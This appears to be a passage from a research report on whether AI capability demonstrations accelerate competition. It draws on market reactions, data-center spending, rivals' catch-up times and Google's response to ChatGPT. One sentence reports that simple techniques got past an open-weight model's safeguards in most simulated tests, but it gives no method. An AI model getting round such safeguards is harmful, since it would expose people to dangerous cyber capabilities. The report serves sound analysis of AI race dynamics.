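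Björkegren suggests that an open-weight model lets a wider range of companies build on it, and that their demand for resources pushes yields up. He adds that investors might expect the gains to go to different people, or that the dates might coincide with other market movements by chance. Whatever the reason for the difference, open and closed models use similar technology, so yields should have moved the same way for both if investors were responding only to the news that a capability exists.

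### Which companies investors favor

Bond yields say nothing about which companies investors expect to benefit. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied this with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. They had records of 380 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from January 2024 to April 2026. From these they built a weekly measure of growth in AI use, and then a "long-short portfolio" of US shares:

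1. For each company, they estimated how strongly its share price had moved with growth in AI use over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for movements in the whole market.
2. They ranked the companies and divided them into five groups of about 680.
3. They calculated the return from buying the top group and betting against the bottom one.
4. They repeated this every week.

The portfolio's return is the return of the top group minus that of the bottom group. A rise in the whole market adds little, because it raises both groups. Between March 2024 and March 2026, the portfolio earned an average of 0.604% a week. The top group gained 0.441% a week relative to a risk-free investment, and the bottom group lost 0.163%.

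The portfolio did better around major releases. From the release day to the fifth trading day afterward, it earned 1.73% around 29 frontier releases, which Borri and colleagues define as those by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 0.98% around 36 releases by other developers. Some of this reflects known patterns in share returns, such as the tendency of shares that have done well recently to keep doing well. After they adjusted for these patterns, the figures were 0.93%, which is only weakly significant, and 0.25%, which could easily be chance.

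They describe the response to the other releases as "more muted", but the evidence for a difference is weak. The adjusted figures differ by 0.68 percentage points. That difference has a standard error of about 0.62 points, calculated from their published statistics and treating the two groups as independent, so it could easily have arisen by chance.

Most of the portfolio's return didn't depend on releases. It earned an average of 0.343% in weeks without a frontier release, and Borri and colleagues conclude that much of the return builds up gradually. Investors can also learn about AI from customers, company results and their own use of models, so a developer that skipped a public launch would remove only one of their sources.

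The portfolio is also not a bet on AI developers. Among large US companies, AppLovin, whose software helps app makers advertise, had the share price that moved most closely with AI use. The vaccine maker Moderna had the most negative relationship with AI use, and the chipmaker AMD was also among the most negative. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in this period. So the higher returns around frontier releases suggest that investors changed their minds about which companies AI will help or hurt, but don't show that investors expected more spending on frontier models.

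### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Averaging market reactions across releases obscures how much the content of each demonstration matters. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares two Chinese open-weight models that were released 18 months apart and were both close to the frontier at release.

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning, but DeepSeek charged \$2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged \$60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also said that the computing to train the underlying model had cost about \$5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. One estimate for GPT-4 was \$79 million. Analysts later questioned DeepSeek's figures, but investors reacted to them at the time. If a developer could build a frontier model for so little, the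 industry might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. According to The Straits Times' *China's Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout*, the company claimed that K3 beat every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall. But K3 wasn't especially cheap. Moonshot charged \$15 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol but more than three times that of GLM-5.2, a slightly weaker model from its Chinese rival Z.ai. K3 also used an unusually large number of tokens, so running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests on it cost \$2,437, only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

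Taboga calculated how much prices changed between the market close on January 24 and January 27, 2025, for R1, and between July 15 and July 17, 2026, for K3:

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| US-listed chip companies (SOX index) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
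| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | no data | −35.1% |

The broad indexes fell by almost the same amount both times, but Nvidia lost the most after R1, while Moonshot's Chinese competitors lost the most after K3. Z.ai was hit especially hard, as its GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until then. Taboga interprets this to mean that R1 changed investors' estimates of the cost of building AI, while investors learned from K3 that another company could supply a frontier model at roughly the existing price. That hurts companies that mainly sell models. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models, but they have large businesses in other areas, and their shares barely moved.

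These are raw price changes, and Taboga warns against treating them as effects of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, chip shares were also falling generally, and fighting between the US and Iran had resumed. Other news could have made the falls larger or smaller, so the effects of the releases could even have been larger than the falls.

Alphabet is an example of the problem. *Nasdaq drops 1% after China’s latest AI breakthrough rattles tech stocks* (Towfighi and Isidore, 2026) reports that its shares fell 4% on July 16, after news that it was delaying a flagship AI model, and about another 2% the next day. Most of its 6.5% fall may therefore have been unrelated to K3. An index of chip companies had fallen more than 20% from its late-June peak by July 17, but it fell only a little over 2% on that day.

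Subtracting the fall in the Nasdaq 100 from the fall in each share price roughly adjusts for general market news. By this measure, Nvidia lost 14 percentage points more than the index after R1. After K3, Nvidia lost only 1.5 points more than the index, while Z.ai lost 32 points more. The Nasdaq is a poor benchmark for Z.ai, which is listed in Hong Kong, but Nvidia's fall in 2025 and Z.ai's in 2026 are probably too large to be explained by general market news. Smaller changes, such as Meta's, could have many causes.

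### From prices to a faster race

A fall in Nvidia's share price makes its shareholders poorer on paper but doesn't take cash from the company or from a data-center budget. Prices affect what a company can spend mainly when it raises money, and the effects in the bond studies are small. If a developer borrows \$10 billion at an interest rate 0.1 percentage points lower, it saves \$10 million a year, which is unlikely to bring a new model forward by much.

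The effect could be larger for a young company that depends on selling shares. After a 35% fall, Z.ai would have to sell about 50% more shares to raise the same amount. Moonshot was reportedly planning to list its shares at a valuation of about \$30 billion. K3 may therefore have made it easier for Moonshot to raise money and harder for its closest competitors. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reports that shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 5.4% because investors expected competition between developers to increase spending on infrastructure.

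Some demonstrations lower the expected value of building a frontier model. After K3's release, one market analyst said that estimates of the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen by \$314 billion. Investors had reason to doubt, as they did after R1's release, that leading the field would be profitable, which could make them less willing to fund frontier models.

But AI progress could speed up even when share prices fall. If R1 showed that developers could train strong models with less computing power, they could get more out of the chips they already had, even as investors expected Nvidia to sell fewer. Investors can also be wrong about spending. Towfighi and Isidore note that US shares recovered quickly after the fall in January 2025, and that technology companies kept building AI data centers.

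Share prices are even weaker evidence about safety, because the same fall in price could affect it in different ways. A company that has just lost a third of its value may feel pressure to release its next model with less testing, or it may be unable to afford that model at all.

Developers also can't use event studies to decide whether to announce a model more quietly, because these studies compare release dates with ordinary dates, rather than with dates on which someone released an equally capable model without publicity. DeepSeek published its \$5.6 million estimate on December 27, 2024, a month before Nvidia's shares fell sharply. R1 came out on January 20, but prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, once figures on its popularity and outside analyses had circulated. This suggests that publicity affected when investors reacted. But R1 also provided new evidence that a model built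 on that cheap base could reason about as well as o1. With less publicity, investors might have taken a few more weeks to notice, and Nvidia's shares might have fallen just as far.

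## Whether spending on AI rose faster after the demonstrations

A demonstration could speed up a race by bringing in money, and many people think ChatGPT did this. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at the market research firm Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that spending on the largest data centers had "ballooned" since ChatGPT came out and "AI fever took hold".

Spending on AI was already growing before November 2022, so some of the later increase would have happened anyway. Extending the earlier trend gives a simple estimate of that part, which can then be compared with actual spending.

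### Capital spending by cloud companies

Capital spending is money a company spends on long-lived assets, such as buildings and servers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control 58% of the world's capacity in very large data centers, and frontier developers rent much of their computing power from these companies.

Charles Fitzgerald, a technology investor, adds up the three companies' capital spending every year on his blog, Platformonomics. *Follow the CAPEX* (2020) gives a total of \$68 billion for 2018. The 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions continue the series, and *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* adds 2025. For 2026, *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports the companies' own forecasts from October, which total about \$590 billion.

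Between 2018 and 2022, spending grew by an average of 16.9% a year. The third column of this table extends that growth from 2022 onward:

| Year | Actual (\$ billion) | Earlier trend (\$ billion) | Gap (\$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 68 | | |
| 2019 | 73.5 | | |
| 2020 | 97 | | |
| 2021 | 124 | | |
| 2022 | 127 | | |
| 2023 | 127 | 148 | −21 |
| 2024 | 212 | 174 | +38 |
| 2025 | 344 | 203 | +141 |
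| 2026 | about 590 | 237 | about +353 |

Spending was below its earlier trend in 2023 and far above it by 2025. If that trend had continued, the companies would have needed more than three extra years to reach the 2025 level.

The gap depends heavily on which years set the trend. In 2017, the three companies spent about \$44 billion, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2018). From then until 2021, spending grew 29% a year, and extending that rate gives \$347 billion for 2025, slightly more than the companies spent. This trend is probably too steep, because Amazon's total includes warehouses, and Amazon doubled its warehouse network during the pandemic. The 2017 figure also leaves out some Amazon leases that later figures include. From 2021 to 2022, spending grew only 2.4%, and extending that rate puts 2025 spending \$208 billion above the trend. By 2026, spending is above all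 these trends by \$141 billion to \$450 billion.

The flat total in 2023 is some evidence against the idea that ChatGPT led companies to spend more, though it was flat partly because Amazon cut its warehouse spending. If we count only the cloud division, AWS, for Amazon, the three companies' spending rose about 12% that year, from \$87.5 billion to \$98.3 billion. But Microsoft's spending rose by \$12.8 billion, more than the entire increase, while Google's grew 2% and that of AWS fell 10%. Meta also cut its spending.

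Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and ran ChatGPT in its own data centers, so it was not a rival learning from ChatGPT that a capability was possible. It needed more servers partly because so many people were using ChatGPT.

Capital spending by the companies that might have been reacting to a rival grew faster in 2024, rising 63% at Google and more than doubling at AWS. Platformonomics attributes the delay to the years it takes to obtain permits, power and equipment. That is plausible, but a delay of a year or more makes it hard to separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of GPT-4, new customer orders and the end of Amazon's cost-cutting.

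Measuring from 2023 makes the later growth look faster. *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, by the research group Epoch AI, starts there. It used company filings to apply one definition of capital spending to the three companies plus Meta and Oracle, and found growth of about 70% a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. In Fitzgerald's figures for three companies, growth up to 2025 averages 65% a year measured from 2023, but 39% measured from 2022.

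Growth has since sped up further. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that Epoch's five companies spent \$230.4 billion in their most recent quarter, up from \$105.8 billion a year earlier. This acceleration came nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, so it is hard to attribute to ChatGPT.

### Private investment in AI companies

Capital spending by cloud companies doesn't include the money that investors put into developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic while they were privately held. Such private investment in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, reached \$170.9 billion in 2025, more than three times the 2024 total, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

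Private investment in AI of all kinds also surged, but not right after ChatGPT came out. It fell from \$145 billion in 2021 to \$113 billion in 2022 and \$104 billion in 2023, then rose to \$151 billion in 2024 and \$345 billion in 2025. Extending the earlier trend isn't much use for estimating what investment would have been without ChatGPT, because investment was falling when it was released.

Generative AI companies could have raised more even while the total fell, if investors moved money out of other kinds of AI. But Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026) warns that the data rely on keywords and industry tags to identify these companies, which can misclassify them. After ChatGPT, companies seeking funding had a good reason to start describing themselves as generative AI companies, so some of the category's apparent growth may come from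 relabeling.

A few very large deals also account for much of the total. OpenAI's \$40 billion funding round in 2025 equaled almost a quarter of that year's investment in generative AI. The money went to the company behind the best-known demonstration, so it could equally have extended OpenAI's lead or intensified the race.

The increase was also uneven between countries, although people everywhere saw the same models. In 2025, private AI investment grew 160% in the United States, 32% in China and 7% in Europe. If demonstrations attract money, they seem to do so mainly where investors are ready to supply it. The comparison is unfair to China, though, because the data exclude its state investment funds, which had put an estimated \$184 billion into AI companies by 2023.

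Adding private investment to capital spending would count some money twice. An investor can put \$1 billion into a developer, which pays it to a cloud company, which spends it on servers.

### Computing power for training

More spending makes the next capability arrive sooner only if some of it goes into building better models. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power developers use to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

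The estimate shows no change in the growth rate after ChatGPT, but Epoch fitted a single rate to the whole period, which could hide one. If growth had been fourfold a year for the three years before ChatGPT and sixfold a year for the three years after it, the average would have been 4.9, almost exactly what Epoch found. But after those six years, developers would have been using 3.4 times as much computing power as they would have at the old rate, a level they would otherwise have reached ten or eleven months later.

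Sales of AI chips provide better evidence of a surge. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 these additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Flat total capital spending in 2023 doesn't mean that ChatGPT had no effect, because companies could have bought far more AI chips and less of other things.

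The sixfold growth may not all be due to the demonstrations either. Nvidia's new H100 chip, which led the surge, was much more powerful than its predecessor. Many of the chips also went to running models for users rather than training new ones. And comparing 2023 with later years can't show whether growth was faster than before ChatGPT.

### Other reasons for the increase

Some of the spending began before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. Alsop (2022) reported in *Hyperscalers propel data centre CAPEX to new heights* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had increased their data-center spending by 45% in the second quarter of 2022. Dell'Oro Group, the research firm that produced the figure, attributed the increase partly to the adoption of accelerated computing, which includes AI chips. The total for 2022 doesn't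 show this growth because Amazon was spending less on its retail business.

The cloud companies were also earning more. According to Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX*, the largest operators' revenue from cloud services, social media and search grew by an average of 18% a year in the two years to mid-2025. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft had increased their capital spending at that rate from 2022, they would have spent \$209 billion in 2025, \$135 billion less than they actually did.

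Revenue growth of this kind therefore roughly accounts for the earlier trend, but not for the increase above it. Companies have been spending against revenue they expect but don't yet have. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports an Epoch analysis in which capital spending grew about 70% a year and cash from operations only 23%. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than their businesses brought in. That could push them to release products sooner to earn the money back, but the spending figures don't measure changes in how much they test those products.

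Synergy estimated that generative AI was adding about \$50 billion a quarter to the operators' revenue by mid-2025. People pay for AI partly because earlier releases showed them what it could do, so subtracting all the spending growth that revenue explains would remove some of the effect we want to measure.

Interest rates and chip supply also complicate the comparison. Rates rose in 2022, which discouraged borrowing and may have made the earlier trend too low to be a fair baseline. In 2023, AI chips were scarce enough that Microsoft listed their availability among its business risks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified advanced packaging and memory as the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025. When supply is this tight, a developer that responds to a demonstration by ordering more chips may take them from another developer or drive up the price, in which case spending rises faster than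 computing power.

Finally, even if ChatGPT caused the whole gap, releasing it later might have delayed much of the spending rather than prevented it. Anthropic already had a version of Claude in 2022, and another company could have released a popular chatbot if OpenAI had waited. If that chatbot had come out six months after ChatGPT did, and all subsequent spending had been delayed by six months, the three cloud companies would have spent about \$270 billion in 2025 instead of \$344 billion. The \$74 billion difference is about half the gap in the table.

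### Spending after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's R1 is a useful second test because investors initially expected its low reported cost to reduce spending on chips.

Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose 62% in 2024, the year before R1's release, and about as fast in 2025, at 66%. In the third quarter of 2026, it was 84% higher than a year earlier.

The companies also spent more in 2025 than they had planned around the time of R1's release. By February, Amazon expected to spend about \$105 billion that year, Google \$75 billion and Meta \$60–65 billion. They spent \$134.7 billion, \$91.5 billion and \$72.2 billion, about 23% more in total. But they sometimes exceed their forecasts anyway. In October 2024, Amazon forecast that it would spend \$75 billion that year, and it spent \$83.9 billion even though less than three months remained for its plans to change.

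Demand for chips didn't fall either. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled in the year to April 2026, from \$44 billion to \$82 billion. Weekly use of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, grew from 0.53 trillion tokens when R1 came out to 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew nearly fortyfold, although their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%.

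Taboga considers this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total use of it. If each task needs 90% less computing but people do 20 times as many tasks, total computing doubles. Developers were also moving toward reasoning models and agents, which use more tokens per task. OpenAI had released o1 before R1 came out, so R1 doesn't account for all of that shift.

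These figures show that any saving from R1 was too small to stop demand from growing, but not that R1 increased demand, because spending might have grown just as fast, or faster, without it. The timing of changes in spending can also be misleading. According to Platformonomics, Microsoft slowed its data-center construction and gave up some leases in late 2024, then reversed course a quarter later. If the slowdown had started a few months later, many people would probably have blamed R1.

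### The reasons executives give

It would be stronger evidence than a trend if an executive clearly said that a rival's model had led the company to spend more. In the October 2026 earnings-call remarks that Fitzgerald quotes, executives instead talk about customers and opportunity. Amazon calls AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and points to companies that want to run AI on its servers. Meta says its agent, Muse, takes a lot of computing power to run. In early 2025, Microsoft also justified its plans by citing "strong demand signals" and orders that customers had already signed.

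This is only weak evidence that rivals' models don't matter. Executives on these calls are trying to reassure shareholders, who would probably rather hear about paying customers than about fear of a competitor.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came closer to describing a race when he said that Meta will have "industry-leading levels of compute", as quoted by Platformonomics. If Google builds more data centers, Meta has to build more to stay ahead, even if Google never demonstrates a new model. Companies publish their capital spending every quarter, so a developer that didn't demonstrate its models would still give its rivals this reason to spend.

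## How soon rivals matched what had been shown

Companies that spend more after a demonstration don't necessarily catch up sooner, so a more direct test is to measure how long other developers took to match a capability after one had shown it. The best-documented case is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020.

### The models that followed GPT-3

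In 2022, Ben Cottier studied the spread of this technology for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He did case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts. Seven of the models were "GPT-3-like", meaning that they were similar to GPT-3 in design and purpose and at least about as capable. The other two were clearly weaker.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta produced OPT-175B two years after the paper. It was the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3 and the first comparable model whose weights outside researchers could get. OPT-175B scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, and Cottier counted their performance as equal.

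DeepMind didn't publish Gopher until a year after training it, so judging by published papers alone would put its delay at 19 months. Meta's two-year delay makes replication look harder than it was, because most of that time passed before Meta started. Meta then produced the trained model in 78 days and waited about four months to publish. By the time it started, the work was also much cheaper, partly because of better chips. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost Meta \$1.7 million, compared with \$12 million for GPT-3.

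The main obstacle for followers was computing power, which cost about 16 times as much as salaries in an average project. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but couldn't get enough chips, and ended up with a model about a ninth of the size. The second obstacle was finding engineers who knew how to train very large models. Data and ideas were smaller obstacles, because data was cheap and most of the ideas had been published.

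Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data, but according to Cottier they had not recognized how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictably models would improve as they got bigger. He therefore ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important factor in speeding up the developers that followed, ahead of donated computing power and free training software.

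His best guess is that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. He first estimated, mostly from trends in training computation, that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than researchers would have expected. He then lowered that figure, partly because the leading developers were already getting more interested in language models. A former Google engineer also told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind, but that his colleagues had started scaling their models before the paper came out. Since Gopher was better than GPT-3, any time DeepMind saved would have moved the frontier forward as well as reducing OpenAI's lead.

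The six months cover everything rivals learned from GPT-3, including the method in the paper. Cottier's estimates for technical details alone are smaller. Copying GPT-3's published training settings saved EleutherAI about a month. A lack of free training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks. So for a large company, knowing that the approach worked probably helped more than knowing the details.

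OpenAI tried to avoid attracting attention to GPT-3 by writing the paper in a deliberately dull style and not publishing its usual blog post. Web searches for GPT-3 stayed low for six weeks, then rose sharply in mid-July, when people with early access posted examples of it writing working code. This suggests that letting people use a model attracts far more public attention than publishing its test scores. But researchers at DeepMind could read the paper, and may have heard rumors before it came out, so public attention may be a poor guide to what influenced them.

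All these figures are rough. Cottier warns that his estimates often span an order of magnitude and that many of his conclusions rest on intuition.

### From o1 to R1

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it withheld both the training method and the full text of the model's reasoning, so the release showed little more than that such a model was possible. DeepSeek still matched o1 within months.

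Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models when it came out on January 20, 2025. OpenAI had released its preview of o1 exactly 130 days earlier, on September 12, 2024.

DeepSeek could learn from o1 that training a model to reason at length improves its results on hard problems, and what scores to aim for. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes R1 as the work of a company that switched to reasoning models extremely quickly, before many American companies did. If DeepSeek did switch, o1 is the obvious reason. But those American companies had seen o1 too, so the demonstration can't explain why DeepSeek was faster.

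Taboga cites a later peer-reviewed estimate that R1's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices on problems and is rewarded for its successes, used about \$294,000 of computing. That is about 5% of what DeepSeek said it had spent on computing for the underlying model. When an idea is this cheap to try, the main obstacle is deciding to try it, so seeing o1 could have saved DeepSeek a lot of time. But some developer would probably have tried such a cheap idea before long even without o1.

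OpenAI's o1 probably brought R1 forward, but it's impossible to tell by how much from the 130-day gap alone. Meta built OPT-175B in 78 days, so a capable team that already had a strong base model might have been able to start after seeing o1 and finish by January. DeepSeek could also have been working on reasoning long before September.

### The lag between closed and open-weight models

Several groups now track how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap is also a rough measure of how far Chinese developers are behind American ones.

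For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days between the release of its weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. No open-weight model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

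Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* makes a similar calculation for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and averages the results. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is significantly better.

Other estimates use narrower measures. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports an estimate by Mozilla, a nonprofit that advocates for open models, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, in The Decoder, covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's index of cybersecurity skills.

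| Source | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AI Security Institute, in The Decoder | Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

*How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The private benchmarks are probably more accurate, because developers can tune their models to a test they have seen.

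These lags also understate how long a developer keeps a capability to itself, because Raschka and Epoch start from an open-weight model and look back. We need to start from a closed model and look forward to find out how long rivals take to match it.

By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind closed models when it came out in July 2024, apparently counting from GPT-4o's release on May 13. That count starts with the first closed model to reach Llama's score, so it doesn't necessarily mean Llama had caught up with GPT-4o. On a combination of four tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Llama scored 86 and GPT-4o 95.5. DeepSeek V3 came close with 94.1 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

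GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's general index when it came out in August 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed it with 151.6 in April 2026, more than eight months later. The scores are uncertain by several points, so under Epoch's rule an earlier open-weight model could count as matching GPT-5 even if it scored slightly lower.

All these calculations count from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open-weight models are further behind the leading companies' internal models.

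### Copying a model's answers

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's outputs, could partly explain how quickly rivals followed, but only where they can use the stronger model. Even a published proof gives them only one example to train on.

A model's reasoning is especially useful to developers copying it, because it shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning but DeepSeek showed R1's, so developers that came after R1 had much more to copy. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that hidden reasoning is now an obstacle for DeepSeek. It also reports that Chinese developers are commonly believed to owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of them deny this.

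If followers depended heavily on distillation, a capability that a developer announced but didn't release should stay exclusive for longer. Claude Mythos Preview is a partial test. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but opened it only to trusted organizations that defend against cyberattacks. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete cyberattack tools on its own.

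Five months is about as long as open-weight models take to match closed models that are on sale, so withholding Mythos doesn't seem to have delayed Z.ai much. But other strong models went on sale in the meantime, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which did best in the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. Z.ai could have learned from those models, whether or not it distilled them. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

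Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Such weak safeguards make the spread of the capability more dangerous, but they don't show that competition made Z.ai careless. Z.ai might have released the model with the same safeguards even if it had never heard of Mythos.

American developers are now making distillation harder, which could provide another test. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months. But the US tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at around the same time, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it can't get enough chips. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell which change caused it.

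### Reaching the same result independently

Rivals may also match a capability quickly without imitating anyone. Developers buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, so they could reach similar results at about the same time.

A steady lag between a leader and a follower is not by itself evidence of imitation. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If a follower always has half as much as the leader, and capability depends only on computing power, the follower will reach each of the leader's levels about five months later, even if it never hears about the leader's work.

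Real followers often have much less than half the leader's computing power. Epoch AI's rough estimates are 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for the open-weight Kimi K2.5, about eleven times fewer. At fivefold growth a year, closing that gap would take 18 months. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. Its developer, Moonshot, must have used computing power more efficiently than OpenAI had. It could have found efficient methods itself, learned them from published research, or distilled other models. So scaling up in parallel probably doesn't explain the lag by itself, but this doesn't show that demonstrations explain the rest.

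Cottier thinks independent discovery played little part in the spread of GPT-3-like models. He notes that no other company publicized one for a year after the GPT-3 paper, although a year was more than enough time to build one. But DeepMind had finished Gopher by then without announcing it, so a lack of announcements is weak evidence. He also estimates that, if OpenAI hadn't published, another developer would have taken about six months to reach the same result. He derived this figure from the same evidence as his estimate of a six-month speed-up, so it doesn't independently support that estimate.

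Similarities between models can reveal some kinds of imitation. Two teams working independently are unlikely to make all the same arbitrary choices, so a shared set of unusual training settings suggests that one team copied the other. But a team that learned only that something was possible would still have to make those choices itself, so its model could look original even if the team started only because of a rival's demonstration.

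Internal records would be more useful for detecting that effect. If DeepSeek moved researchers and chips to reasoning in the weeks after September 12, 2024, o1 probably made a difference. If a reasoning project was already under way and its budget and schedule didn't change, o1 probably contributed little.

Researchers could also check whether rivals take longer to match capabilities that developers keep secret than publicly demonstrated ones of similar difficulty. For example, the Korean company Naver announced a GPT-3-like model in 2021 while Gopher was still secret, so it can't have been reacting to Gopher, though it had seen GPT-3. Researchers would need enough such cases, and developers would have to reveal when their unreleased models first reached each level.

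## Whether rivals hurried their own releases

A company that has already built a model can release it within days of a rival's demonstration, without new research. A quick launch is therefore weak evidence that the demonstration sped up AI progress. We also need to know whether the company was about to launch anyway, and whether it cut safety testing short to launch sooner.

### Google's reaction to ChatGPT

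When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Google already had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, which it had introduced in May 2021 but kept from general use. Grant and Metz explained in The New York Times that December that Google was reluctant to release it because chatbots could produce false or hateful text and damage the company's reputation. People who get a direct answer also have less reason to click on advertisements, which brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue.

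Google already knew that a chatbot like ChatGPT was possible, but it learned from the release that a great many people wanted to use one despite its mistakes.

Google executives defended their caution at first. Staff raised concerns about ChatGPT at a company meeting in mid-December (Hemmadi, 2022, *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*). According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, answered that Google had more of a reputation to lose than a small startup and had to move more conservatively.

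Less than two months later, on February 6, 2023, Google announced its chatbot Bard, which it opened to the public in the United States and Britain on March 21. Bard initially ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, so the launch didn't depend on a new discovery. Before ChatGPT came out, Google had held LaMDA back for a year and a half and had not announced a date for a public chatbot. ChatGPT probably brought the launch forward by at least several months.

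Some accounts of what happened inside Google are better sourced than others. Grant and Metz cite a memo and an audio recording for their report that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. They give no source for their claims that management had declared a "code red" and that Google had moved staff from research and from Trust and Safety onto new AI products. Business Insider's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* (2023) repeated a later New York Times report that the two founders had met with executives to discuss AI strategy.

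The best evidence that Google accepted more risk is a slide presentation that The New York Times described in January 2023. In it, Google planned a "green lane" for approving AI products faster and said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it would take. Bloomberg reported in April that a senior manager had overruled reviewers who thought Bard wasn't ready. The manager replied that she had reported the risks to senior leaders, who decided on a limited, experimental launch. The slides are good evidence of what Google intended, but they don't show how much review time it cut.

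Two unnamed people told The Washington Post that Dean had instructed staff in February 2023 to publish research only after Google had turned it into products. If they were right, ChatGPT led Google to release products sooner but share ideas later, which would have slowed rivals that relied on its papers.

It is harder to tell whether Google's own research sped up. Moving researchers onto products could have slowed it at first. But in April 2023 Google merged its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, and Pichai said this would significantly accelerate its progress. The labs were doing similar work and chips were scarce, so they might have merged anyway, though ChatGPT probably made the merger more urgent.

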